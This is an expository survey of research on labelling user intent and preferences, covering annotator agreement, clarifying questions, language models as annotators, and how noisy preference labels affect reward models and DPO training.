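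Krippendorff's alpha was 0.701, but Jin and colleagues removed 38% of the samples, 23% because the criterion was too vague or too specific and 15% because the annotators couldn't agree. As with HelpSteer2, part of the agreement may come from this filtering. The three annotators, all PhD students, were also among the paper's authors, and they wrote the criteria with both outputs in front of them. Jin and colleagues didn't have anyone judge the same pairs without a criterion, so we can't tell from this score how much the criteria helped.

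Annotators can still disagree a lot when the criterion is narrow. For *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), annotators judged which of two images better matched a description, and the researchers had designed one to be correct and the other to be wrong. Kappa between pairs of annotators averaged 0.681 and ranged from 0.405 to 0.874.

When a request is underspecified, annotators may need facts about the user more than a criterion. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, supplied these facts in the form of short follow-up questions and answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", the context might be that the user has hypertension. Three evaluators judged each pair of answers, some with the context and some without. The context raised agreement between people by about 3 to 5 percentage points, though the rise wasn't always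 statistically significant. With the context, evaluators also mentioned surface qualities such as style less often when they explained their choices.

The context may not explain all of this fairly small gain. Evaluators who saw it had to first check whether each answer met each of the user's stated needs, while the others had no such checklist. Language models also invented the users by writing the follow-up questions and choosing the replies to them. The experiment therefore shows that people agree slightly more when they judge what would suit a described user. A dataset builder who wants valid labels needs the real user's circumstances, because an invented hypertension diagnosis could make every annotator agree on the wrong answer.

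### Ties and degrees of preference

Letting annotators mark a tie can raise or lower agreement. When nobody has a preference, a forced choice makes annotators pick at random, while a tie option lets them all agree. When everyone slightly prefers A, a forced choice gives perfect agreement. But with a tie option, if half the annotators consider the difference too small to count, two annotators chosen at random will agree only half the time. This lower agreement doesn't mean the labels are worse, because they now record how small the difference is.

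Forcing people to pick a winner gives the least information when the two options are close. *ReFigBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, compared people's choices with an automated judge's scores. When people named a winner, the judge agreed 87.0% of the time if its scores differed by more than ten points, but only 46.7% of the time if they differed by less than two. The researchers concluded that such small differences should count as ties.

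"Tie" can also mean several things. In the image study, it covered two good matches, two bad matches and no clear preference. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) proposes separating indifference from uncertainty with two sliders per answer, one for support and one for opposition. Whatever remains out of 100% counts as hesitation. Support of 40% and opposition of 40% leave 20% hesitation and count as neutral, while 30% and 20% leave 50% and count as unsure. Annotators would have to set four sliders for every comparison, and they would probably use them as differently as they use rating scales. A few buttons, such as "much better", "slightly better", "about the same" and "can't tell", would capture most of the same distinctions. The strength of a preference is worth recording because people who judged chatbot answers again after three days repeated strong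 preferences more often than slight ones.

### Training, selection and discussion

Kraus and Kroll recommend practice tasks, short sessions, pilot studies and attention checks. These should reduce careless errors, but considerable disagreement remained in their own study. They asked people whether 50 questions called for a subjective or value-based answer. Everyone saw an example and did a practice question first, and the researchers excluded six of the 86 participants for failing an attention check. Agreement among the other 80 was low (alpha = 0.21). However, the questions were unusually hard, because the researchers had picked ones on which two classifiers disagreed, and the study had no untrained group for comparison.

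Training can change what people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers taught people to compare examples of behaviour using one of two formulas that learning algorithms use to interpret preferences. The resulting labels fitted that formula significantly better. Such training helps if the algorithm would otherwise misread people's choices, but it also teaches people which considerations should count. On questions of taste, it could therefore replace the preference that the builder wanted to measure.

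Dropping annotators who often disagree with their colleagues has a similar problem, because it raises agreement for the same reason that dropping disputed labels does. Kraus and Kroll instead recommend recruiting annotators from the people who will use the system. This may well lower agreement, because real users differ, but the disagreement will be closer to what the system has to handle.

Discussion is the hardest method to justify for settling labels. In Chu and colleagues' study of conversational search, outside annotators reached almost perfect agreement after discussion, but their labels matched the user's own no better than before. Discussing disputed items is still a good way to find gaps in the guidelines, provided that the dataset builder keeps the original labels and then tests the revised guidelines on people who weren't in the discussion.

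### What better protocols did for Skywork

Giving annotators better information may help more than giving them better instructions. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had the same annotators check three similar sets of preference pairs under different conditions, then trained a reward model on each set. The starting model averaged 71.0 on a group of benchmarks.

| What annotators had | Reward model's score | Gain |
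|---|---|---|
| The conversation and both answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also notes on the type of task, the qualities a user would want and how to judge this pair | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also a full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants for checking facts and code | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The three sets could differ by up to 0.6 points before any checking, so the first gain may not be real, and the difference between the first two is about as uncertain. The gain from the full protocol is much clearer, but it is in benchmark performance rather than agreement. About three-quarters of the pairs in the wider collection were also classed as objective. Annotators can use a search engine to check a date in an answer, but not to find out how long the user wanted the answer to be.

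Liu and colleagues found that many pairs remained ambiguous even with the notes. In some, the user had asked something vague, and both answers were clarifying questions with slightly different wording. Annotators discarded pairs they couldn't decide, and the team gave priority to objective, uncontroversial ones, so the labels are cleaner partly because the hardest questions of taste are missing. The team concluded that some preferences are "inherently ill-defined or non-universal" and acknowledged that their protocol may miss minority preferences.

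### Asking the user

Users can settle some questions that outside annotators can't under any protocol. The simplest way is to ask users while they are using the system, before they forget why they came. Asking before the answer appears records their goal, and asking afterwards records their satisfaction. It's better not to substitute one for the other, because people may change their goal after reading the answer, or like an answer to a question they didn't ask.

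A system should ask a follow-up question only when the answer would change what it does. Malaviya and colleagues' queries had more than nine follow-up questions each on average, and few people would answer that many to find out, for example, whether coffee is good for them.

den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition*, offer a way to decide. Their method turns a classifier's probabilities into a set of plausible intents, and the size of the set determines whether to ask:

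1. **Score some labelled messages.** Take $n$ messages that the classifier did not train on. The score of each is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to its recorded intent, so a high score means a bad miss.
2. **Choose a cut-off.** Decide how often the set may miss the recorded intent, say $\alpha = 0.1$. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. Call it $\hat{q}$.
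3. **Build the set.** For a new message, include every intent whose probability is at least $1-\hat{q}$.
4. **Act on its size.** If the set has one intent, go ahead. If it has a few, ask the user to choose. If it has more than a fixed limit, ask them to rephrase or pass them to a person.

With 19 labelled messages and $\alpha = 0.1$, the cut-off is the 18th lowest score. If that score is 0.95, the set includes every intent with a probability of at least 0.05. The next table applies this to three bank messages with invented probabilities.

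| Message | Intents in the set | Response |
|---|---|---|
| "I ordered my card three weeks ago and it isn't here" | Card arrival (0.94) | Deal with the missing card |
| "How long will it take for me to get my card?" | Card arrival (0.52), card delivery estimate (0.41) | "Have you already ordered it?" |
| "problem with card" | Nine intents, each between 0.05 and 0.15 | Ask the customer to rephrase |

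One question is enough to resolve the second message. A set can also be empty if no intent reaches the threshold. The published algorithm has no separate rule for empty sets, but asking the customer to rephrase seems sensible.

If new messages resemble the labelled ones, the set will contain the recorded intent at least 90% of the time on average. The rate can be much lower for rare intents. For example, a 95% rate overall could mean 99% for common intents and 59% for rare ones that make up a tenth of messages. The guarantee covers the recorded intent, so if outsiders supplied the labels and misread the customers, the method will reproduce their misreadings.

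On BANKING77, with a target of 97%, the sets contained the recorded intent 98% of the time. The system would have asked a question for about a quarter of messages, with 2.84 options on average, and rejected 4% as too ambiguous. A cruder rule, which answers if one intent has a probability above 97% and otherwise offers the top five, included the recorded intent 97% of the time. It asked less often than the conformal method, but its questions were longer and it lacks the conformal method's guarantee.

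The method had more difficulty with real customers' messages from a Dutch bank. Even with a target of only 90%, about two-thirds of the messages would have led to a question, with 3.46 options on average, and 11% to a rejection. These tests compared the sets with stored labels, so they don't show whether customers would have understood the questions or picked the right option. Den Hengst and colleagues advise offering no more than seven options, based on general research about memory and mental effort. They call for more work on how the number of options affects satisfaction. Their method has no rule for when to stop asking.

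### Who is missing from users' answers?

Users who answer questions about their goals aren't a random sample. A shopper choosing between two necklaces at the counter is more likely to dismiss a survey than one with a month to plan, so the survey would exaggerate the demand for long answers. People also leave out private queries when they can, as searchers could in Verberne and colleagues' study, and dissatisfied users may leave before any question appears.

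Clarifying questions are limited because they list only intents the system already knows. Den Hengst and colleagues tested whether rejecting large sets would also catch requests outside the list. On a version of CLINC150 with such requests added, the ordinary method's F1 score was 0.07, so it missed nearly all of them or raised many false alarms. Tuning it on examples of out-of-scope requests raised the score to 0.91, but would lead to more and longer questions for customers whose requests are on the list. A "none of these" button is an easy precaution. Without one, a customer might have to pick a wrong answer, which would then look like a first-party label.

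Builders can check for some of these gaps by recording how many people saw each question, how many answered, and what those who didn't answer had typed. They could also pay a small random sample of users to answer, since asking everyone gets replies mostly from patient users.

### How to spend a labelling budget

Dataset builders who must rely on annotators can label more items once, label fewer items several times, or relabel items whose labels look wrong. Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) compared these options in *Clean or Annotate*, using a budget of 12,000 labels. For the third option, they trained a model on 10,000 items with one label each, found the 1,000 items whose labels it fitted worst, and bought two more labels for each. The table shows average test scores across models of different sizes.

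| Task | 12,000 items, one label each | 4,000 items, three labels each | 10,000 items, 1,000 rechecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 |
| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 |
| Question answering | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 |

Collecting three labels per item gave the worst results for every task and every model. This is plausible because majority voting improves accuracy but leaves fewer labeled items. For example, if each annotator gets a two-way choice wrong 20% of the time, labeling 12,000 items once each gives about 9,600 correct labels. With the same number of annotations, majority votes on 4,000 items are right about 90% of the time, which gives only about 3,600 correct labels.

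Rechecking suspect labels gave the highest scores in all four rows, but they were only slightly higher than the scores for single labels. Scores typically varied between training runs by 0.5 points on the first two tasks, 1.5 on sentiment and 4.5 on question answering, so the difference could be due to chance. Choosing what to recheck seems to matter, since rechecking 1,000 random items gave lower scores than rechecking the suspect ones on all four tasks. None of these tasks involves intent or chatbot preferences.

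More data isn't always better, however. Liu and colleagues added 12 million unchecked preference pairs to their training data and gained almost nothing, while 290,000 checked pairs were enough to beat the best earlier open reward model. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' result because they bought fresh labels from people doing the task, whereas Liu and colleagues' pool came from over 40 public sources and consisted mostly of AI-generated text with labels of uneven quality. Extra items help when most of their labels are right and the items add something new. Checking is expensive, though. Liu and colleagues put the cost at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, and their annotators completed only 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week.

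Test sets need a different balance. If errors are random, labelling more items once each is still the more efficient way to find out which of two systems is better. At the 20% error rate above, the measured gap between the systems is 60% of its true size with single labels and 79% with majority votes of three. But the same number of labels covers three times as many items when each is labelled once, which more than makes up for the smaller gap. Single labels don't show which items are disputed or how high a score could go, so a builder can label most of the test set once and give a random few hundred items at least four labels each.

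Part of the budget should also go to having annotators relabel items they have already labeled. If 50 annotators each repeat 20 items, that takes 1,000 labels, or about 8% of a 12,000-label budget. With 1,000 repeats, a self-agreement rate of 70% can be measured to within about 3 percentage points. The repeated items should be chosen at random, because repeating only disputed items would make annotators look less consistent than they are. Spreading the repeats over the whole project also helps show whether annotators' standards have changed.

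## Can language models replace human annotators of intent and preference?

Paying people to check labels is slow and expensive, so many dataset builders now use language models instead. At Microsoft's search engine Bing, Thomas and colleagues estimated that a model's labels cost a twentieth as much as those from ordinary crowdworkers, with ten times the throughput. But a model could match human annotators closely and still miss what the user wanted, as outside annotators often do.

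### From a prompt to a million labels

The builder first writes a prompt that defines the categories and the answer format. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses intent labels to compare real chatbot users with simulated ones. Its prompt tells the model to copy each question or request from a message and give it one or more of eight tags. "Information retrieval" covers both "What is the population of Tokyo?" and the bare query "tokyo", while a request for games similar to Minecraft counts as "information discovery".

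People then label a small sample. The builder tries several prompts on part of it, keeps the one whose labels best match the human labels, and measures its errors on the rest of the sample. If the errors are acceptable, the model labels the remaining data.

Labeling with a language model lets researchers classify private messages without reading them. Chatterji and colleagues used this method to sort ChatGPT messages, and OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that the study covered 1.5 million conversations. The researchers tested their prompts on 149 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Agreement between the human annotators had a kappa of 0.46 for topic but only 0.13 for the quality of the interaction, so there is hardly any human standard for judging the model's quality labels.

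WildChat also isn't typical of ChatGPT use. A separate paper, also titled *How people use ChatGPT*, found that WildChat overstates the share of programming by a factor of four to seven. A prompt that works on WildChat may produce different errors on ordinary conversations.

### The case from web search

Thomas and colleagues made the best-known case for model labelling with GPT-4, then among the most capable models available. Bing had been using model labels alongside expert human labellers since late 2022.

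Their first test used 3,000 pairs of queries and documents from TREC. The assessors who judged these documents had also written the queries, so their labels come close to first-party labels. The researchers tried 32 prompts, one for every combination of five optional parts. Kappa between GPT-4 and the assessors ranged from 0.20 to 0.64. The table shows how much each part changed kappa on average.

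| Addition to the prompt | Change in kappa |
|---|---|
| Score topic and trustworthiness before giving an overall score | +0.21 |
| An account of which documents should count as relevant | +0.06 |
| A short description of what the searcher wanted | +0.01 |
| "You are a search quality rater" | −0.04 |
| An instruction to simulate five judges | −0.13 |

Rewording part of the best prompt in 42 ways gave kappas between 0.50 and 0.72, with no obvious reason why some versions did better. The small labelled set matters because nobody could have identified the best wording by reading the prompts. To check that they weren't picking lucky prompts, the researchers randomly split the data in half 1,000 times, each time choosing a prompt on one half and testing it on the other. The chosen prompt beat the plainest one in every split.

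For comparison, an earlier study had people re-judge 120 documents from the same collection. Kappa was 0.24 to 0.52 for crowdworkers and 0.58 for people in a controlled lab.

The second test used labels from Microsoft employees, contractors and members of the public who were searching for their own purposes. They had marked results as good, neutral or bad at or near the time of the search. Their labels gave about 2.5 million pairs of results in which the searcher preferred one to the other. A labeller was right about a pair if it gave the preferred result the higher score.

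| Labeller | Accuracy relative to typical crowdworkers | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +28% | 1/20 |
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 8 |
| Best crowdworkers | +19% | 5 |
| Typical crowdworkers | baseline | 1 |

The paper doesn't report absolute accuracy. If typical crowdworkers ordered 60% of pairs correctly and the gains are proportional, employees would get about 74% right and GPT-4 about 77%. The model's lead over employees would be small, but its labels cost 160 times less. Microsoft also retrained parts of its search ranking on the model's labels and gained about six months' worth of improvement in one step.

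This is much better evidence than a match with other annotators, because it compares the model's labels with the searchers' own preferences. The comparison somewhat favours the model, since Microsoft chose the prompt based on how well it matched searchers' labels. The test data also included descriptions of what each searcher needed, and Thomas and colleagues expect lower accuracy on ordinary queries without them. The description made little difference on TREC, but a query like "hubble telescope achievements" is already fairly clear. A description would matter more for someone who typed "photosynthesis" and wanted a picture.

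### What later tests found

Thomas also co-wrote a more critical study, *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi et al., 2024), which tested nine models on 4,222 passages from later TREC collections. Most of the larger models agreed with the official assessors about as well as people agree with one another. But GPT-4, with an adapted version of the Microsoft prompt, marked 57% of passages as relevant, while the assessors marked 33%.

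The published figures imply that GPT-4 accepted about 40% of the irrelevant passages, compared with about 10% in the original TREC test. Part of the increase may come from a stricter definition of relevance, since passages only related to the query now counted as irrelevant. The new prompt also had no description of what the searcher wanted.

Even a 10% error rate can be a problem when relevant documents are rare. In the original test, 94% of GPT-4's "relevant" labels were correct, but the researchers had chosen a sample in which two-thirds of the documents were relevant. Among all the judged documents in that collection, less than 6% were relevant, so with the same error rates, only about a third of GPT-4's "relevant" labels would be correct.

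Alaofi and colleagues suspected that the models were relying on matching words, so they inserted the query into passages of 100 random words. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 gave about 26% of these passages the top score, "perfectly relevant". The newer GPT-4o mostly avoided this mistake. The basic prompt had an acceptable kappa, so a builder who checked only overall agreement would have missed the problem. The weakness matters in practice because search engines often retrieve irrelevant pages that contain the query words.

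In *LLM-Driven Usefulness Labeling for IR Evaluation*, Dewan, Liu and Shah (2025) adapted the Microsoft prompt to predict how useful searchers had found the pages they clicked on. The models also received the searchers' satisfaction ratings and the time they spent on each page. The best rank correlation with the searchers' own labels was still only 0.38 in one dataset and 0.48 in the other. No outside human annotators attempted the task, so the study doesn't show whether they would have done better.

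Dewan and colleagues also report that the models performed poorly when relevance and usefulness diverged, as when a page matched the query but didn't help. Correlations were near zero in these cases, but they were almost as low for pages that were both relevant and useful, probably because each group covered only a narrow range of usefulness scores. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence that divergent cases are especially hard for the models.

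### How well do models label intents?

Liu, Yun and colleagues compared a language model's intent tags with their own on 90 conversations. Average recall was 0.88 and average precision was 0.77. For every 100 tags the researchers assigned, the model would find roughly 88 and add about 26 that they had not assigned. They identify the model as GPT-5 in the main text but as the smaller GPT-5-mini in the appendix.

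These figures may be too optimistic for real conversations. Only 30 of the 90 conversations were real, and a model played the user in the other 60. In the same paper, the researchers found that simulated users usually make fewer mistakes and reveal more about their circumstances, which probably makes their messages easier to label. They also call the 90 conversations a development set and don't report results on a separate test set.

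Errors can be much more common in one category than another. *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026) checked a model's labels for asking, doing and expressing against human annotators' labels on 194 conversations. The F1 score was 0.84 for asking and 0.77 for doing. For expressing, recall was 0.78 but precision was only 0.35, so the annotators put nearly two-thirds of the conversations the model labeled "expressing" in another category. In this sample, the model used that label 2.2 times as often as the annotators did (0.78/0.35).

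Researchers can use such error rates to correct an estimate of how common a label is. If the model labels 10% of conversations as "expressing", the corrected share is about 4.5%. This correction works only if the checked sample has the same pattern of errors as the full dataset, and it doesn't identify which individual labels are wrong. The researchers had also dropped ambiguous conversations from the sample, which probably made the model seem more accurate.

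*AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) used a much larger sample of 1,600 sessions. The model matched the final human label 83.9% of the time. The kappa between the two human annotators was 0.842, and since kappa can't exceed percentage agreement, they must have agreed on at least 84.2% of sessions. Most of the model's errors involved short, ambiguous or multi-intent messages, which are hard for people too.

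*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* allow a more direct comparison because they report both human–human and human–model kappa.

| Study | What the labels recorded | Between people | Between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* | Whether a user's message was collaborative or directive | 0.51 | 0.20 to 0.40, depending on the task |
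| *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* | Type of proposition | 0.45 | 0.45 and 0.68 |
| *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* | Persuasion strategy | 0.66 | 0.57 and 0.74 |
| *Adopt ≠ Adapt* | Whether the user's task was completed | 0.25 | 0.12 and 0.29 |

The model labeled propositions and persuasion strategies about as well as a second human annotator. It did worse at distinguishing collaborative messages from directive ones. The samples had only 100 to 300 items, so small differences mean little.

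*Adopt ≠ Adapt* examined the mismatches and found that the model was mostly detecting whether the user had a concrete task at all, which kappa alone wouldn't have revealed. A conversation that begins and ends with "Hi", for example, has no task to complete. The sample contained equal numbers of conversations that the model had labelled completed, partially completed and not completed, although the last label was rare in the full dataset. The model matched the two annotators on 52% and 39% of the sample, but on an estimated 72% and 81% of the full dataset.

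In *Mind the Goal* (2025), human reviewers and models disagreed in 13% of dialogues about where a user's goal began and ended or how good a reply was. The researchers blamed unclear definitions and hoped to reduce disagreement by adding human corrections to the prompts. This should make the model agree with the reviewers more often, but its labels will better reflect what users wanted only if the reviewers understood them.

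### When models agree with one another

Some dataset builders have several models label the same item and treat agreement as a sign of quality. In *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), three PhD students and six models compared the same 300 pairs of Chinese chatbot answers. The students agreed with one another on 77% to 80% of pairs, while the models agreed with one another on 90% to 96%. On average, a model and a student agreed on 83%.

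The 83% is good evidence that the models often predict what people prefer. The higher agreement among models is harder to interpret, partly because the models and students labeled the answers differently. Jin, Shen and colleagues had each model score both answers on four qualities, repeated this with the answers in reverse order, and averaged the results. Each student gave one verdict and could call a tie. Averaging removes some random variation, so the models would probably have agreed more than the students even if their underlying judgments were no more alike.

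Agreement between models sets an upper limit on their average accuracy, but high agreement doesn't show that they are accurate. If two models agree on 93% of two-way choices, one of them is wrong on each of the other 7%, so their average accuracy can't exceed 96.5%. But each could be right only 80% of the time. Two such models would agree on 68% of items if their mistakes were independent, and on 93% if they gave the same wrong answer on 16.5% of items. Adding more models with the same faults to a majority vote wouldn't correct those shared wrong answers.

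Shared mistakes are likely because different companies train their models on much of the same text, and often on other models' output. Dsouza and Kovatchev found signs of this when they labelled their 720 items with eight small models. They counted the answer with the lower perplexity, meaning the text more probable under the model, as that model's preference. Llama and Mistral models come from different companies, yet the weighted kappa between them was 0.75 after training to follow instructions and above 0.8 before it, compared with 0.43 between people comparing the same answers. Models also agreed less with people than people did with one another.

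When Dsouza and Kovatchev instead asked four of the models directly for ratings and preferences, the smallest model's answers showed no correlation with the human labels, and the others' correlations were only 0.2 to 0.25. These four models had at most 8 billion parameters and were far weaker than current ones, so the low correlations may not hold for newer models. Still, models from different companies agreed with each other while matching people only moderately, which is a useful warning.

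The models also disagreed on different items than people did. The overlap was below 0.07, about what two unrelated sets would have if models strongly disagreed on 5% of items and people on 13%. The overlap between people's scores and their comparisons was 0.25. Disagreement between models is therefore a poor way to find pairs on which people's tastes differ. Even if people split evenly over the two necklace answers, six models could all choose the long one, and the dataset would record a unanimous preference.

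Models don't always agree with each other, though. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, eight models judged whether arguments would change their beliefs, and kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.19 to 0.55. The models still agreed more with each other than with people.

A disagreement between models doesn't show which one is wrong. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored five public preference datasets with a reward model. In four of them, including one with labels from GPT-4, the reward model gave the recorded winner the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. They treat the mismatches as a sign of unreliable labels, but the reward model could also be wrong.

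### Testing people and models against the user

Human annotators share biases too. In Verberne and colleagues' search study, outsiders agreed with one another about time sensitivity far more than they agreed with the searcher. Alaofi and colleagues note that matching words also influence human judges. So it would be unfair to accept agreement among crowdworkers as proof of quality but reject model labels just because models might share mistakes.

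First-party labels allow a fair test of human annotators and models. A builder can ask a random sample of users what they wanted, then have both people and models label the same messages without seeing the users' answers. The builder should report the errors for each category and how often several labellers make the same mistake. If five models all miss the same users' intentions, a person who makes different mistakes may add more than a sixth model would, even if that person is less accurate overall.

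Comparing labellers of similar quality requires a fairly large sample. Suppose that only one of the two, the person or the model, is right on 15% of messages. With 100 messages, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. With 1,000 messages, it is about 1.2 points. Checks on 90 or 194 conversations can catch a badly flawed prompt, but they can't establish that a model is slightly better than a person.

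The test also needs repeating when the model, prompt or users change. Bing relabelled a fixed set of queries to catch sudden shifts, and trained assessors checked a fresh sample every week. On the rare occasions when the model and the assessors disagreed sharply, investigators sided with the model about as often as with the assessors. As models improved, Microsoft had to collect harder first-party examples to tell good prompts from slightly better ones.

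Newer models will probably misread fewer messages. But even they couldn't reliably infer that someone who typed "photosynthesis" wanted a picture without more information, such as the person's earlier searches or their answer to a clarifying question.

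## What do wrong labels do to a trained model, and can training correct for them?

Both people and language models will get some labels wrong, and few developers can afford to check them all. Random mistakes do surprisingly little harm because they largely cancel out over a big dataset, unlike mistakes that lean in one direction. Researchers have designed most training corrections for random mistakes.

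### What random flips do

Suppose careful annotators would choose answer A over answer B with probability $p$, but each choice has a probability $e$ of flipping before it reaches the dataset, perhaps because someone clicks the wrong button. The recorded share for A then follows the same formula as a test score with random label errors, since it combines votes for A that survived with votes for B that flipped:

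$$\tilde{p} = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

If $p$ is 0.9 and $e$ is 0.2, the recorded share for A is 0.74. In the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap between the answers is $\ln(0.9/0.1)$, or 2.20, with clean labels and $\ln(0.74/0.26)$, or 1.05, with the flipped ones. The gap shrinks by more than half, but A still wins. Subtracting one half from each side shows why:

$$\tilde{p} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

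If the fraction of flipped labels, $e$, is below one half, then $1-2e$ is positive, so the recorded majority label matches the true one.

| Labels flipped | Recorded share for A | Score gap | Labels needed to match clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1× |
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.6× |
| 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 | 2.8× |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 6.3× |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.32 | 25× |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | No number is enough |

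The last column follows from an error bound that Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proved in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024). The bound grows in proportion to $1/(1-2e)$ and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so making up for the flips takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels. The bound applies to one training method under idealized conditions, so the column is only a rough guide. But it suggests that the number of labels needed should rise slowly over the first 10% of flips and much faster over the last 10%.

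Measurements on reward models are consistent with this. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the winner and loser in a random share of Anthropic's preference pairs. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which few developers would notice. The average score gap was more sensitive, halving when 16% of labels were wrong for one model and 33% for another. The formula predicts halving at 25% for close calls and at 19% when $p$ is 0.9.

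A model trained on pure noise still ranked answers by length, so a reward model can appear to have a preference that its labels don't support.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half of its training labels with arbitrary ones. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a test for reward models, fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. Roughly half of the arbitrary labels would be correct by chance, so this resembles flipping about 25% of all the labels.

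### Errors that favor one kind of answer

Now suppose that 60% of careful annotators would choose the short necklace answer and 40% the long one. Some annotators don't read carefully and take length as a sign of effort. As a result, 30% of the votes that should go to the short answer go to the long one, and none go the other way. The long answer's recorded share is

$$0.40 + 0.30 \times 0.60 = 0.58$$

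The long answer now wrongly wins a majority of the labels, although only 18% of them are wrong. If 18% had been flipped at random, the long answer would have received 44% of the labels and the short one would still have won. Collecting more labels in the same way would only make the wrong result look more certain.

This kind of error also spreads beyond the pairs where it happened. A reward model that learns to give extra points for length will do so on every other topic. The chatbot is then trained to produce answers that score highly, so it learns to write longer ones. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that this stage amplifies a reward model's errors instead of averaging them out.

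Errors that depend on the item aren't always so harmful. If annotators make mistakes mostly on close calls, the clear cases keep their correct labels. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) uses this to extend its guarantees for random mislabelling to errors of this type. Errors are dangerous when they correlate with a feature the model can learn, such as length.

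### Are human errors more like random flips or like the length bias?

The best comparison comes from *AlleNoise* (Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab et al., 2024), a dataset of 502,310 product titles from the Polish marketplace Allegro, sorted into 5,692 categories. Users had listed 15% of the products in the wrong category, and the dataset also includes the correct category for each. This let the researchers train the same classifier on clean labels, on the users' real mistakes, and on artificial mistakes at the same 15% rate.

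| Training labels | Accuracy on clean test labels |
|---|---|
| All correct | 74.9% |
| 15% replaced at random | 72.0% |
| 15% swapped between categories that a classifier tends to confuse | 70.8% |
| 15% wrong because of real users' mistakes | 63.7% |

Users' real mistakes lowered the classifier's score by about 11 points, while random ones lowered it by about 3. The users' mistakes had a pattern because people often put specialized products in a more familiar category, such as safety shoes under ankle boots or all-season tires under summer tires. By the end of training, the classifier repeated these mistakes on up to 70% of comparable products it had never seen, but it almost never repeated random errors. The users' mistakes affected 15% of the products, so repeating 70% of those mistakes could account for most of the 11-point loss.

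In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) found the same difference when they trained models to tag the words in tweets as nouns, verbs and so on. They replaced up to 20% of the expert labels. Accuracy on clean test labels stayed high when the replacements were random, but fell steadily when they came from people who had disagreed with the experts. On test labels containing the same human errors, measured accuracy rose because the model had learned to make those errors too, so a developer with only those test labels would have thought the model was improving.

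Chen and Yu corrupted 10% of the training examples in dialogue data with three types of error. Confusing one class with another lowered performance by an average of 0.9%, while adding, dropping or mixing up labels within individual examples lowered it by 2.3%. Errors that imitated bad annotators, such as spam and faulty formatting, lowered it by 9.7%. The comparison is rough because they tested the three types on different tasks and mostly different datasets.

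None of these studies is about chatbot preferences, but they are a good reason to doubt any estimate of the harm from wrong labels that is based only on randomly flipped labels.

### Does 10% more noise really cost 30 points?

Papers on noisy preferences often cite the finding that 10 percentage points more noise can lower a chatbot's win rate by 30 points. Gao, Alon and Metzler reported it in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024). They trained a language model with 770 million parameters, very small by current standards, to summarize Reddit posts and answer users' messages.

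The researchers trained a chatbot with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but scores an answer by how much more probable training has made it. A larger "gold" model defined the correct preference for every pair, and the researchers corrupted a chosen share of these preferences before training. The win rate was the share of test prompts on which the gold model scored the trained chatbot's answer above the answer the chatbot gave before DPO.

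The loss of 20 to 30 points appeared only when the noise rate was above 40%. Below 30%, another 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. With 45% of labels wrong, the trained chatbot still won more than half the time, and it fell below half only when the labels were completely random. This pattern matches the predictions in the first table. Gao and colleagues put typical noise rates at 20% to 40%, so the loss of 20 to 30 points occurred with noisier labels than most real datasets have. Their abstract doesn't mention that the loss appeared only above 40% noise, and neither do later papers that repeat the figure.

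Thirty points may be too low for noise with a pattern. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) flipped labels based on features of the answers, such as length. On a dataset with very clear winners, flipping 10% of the labels cut a small DPO-trained chatbot's win rate from 87% to 34%, leaving it worse than before training. Its accuracy at picking the better of two answers fell only from 98.9% to 93.5%, too small a drop to give much warning. On a second dataset, flipping 10% lowered the win rate by only 7 points, and the win rate was higher at 40% flips than at 20%, so these figures are unstable.

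In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025), Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt studied more natural errors, made by small language models and by people working under time limits. They first trained a chatbot on unreliable example answers, then used DPO with unreliable comparisons. DPO added little or nothing. When they replaced the comparisons with ones that always picked the better answer, DPO helped.

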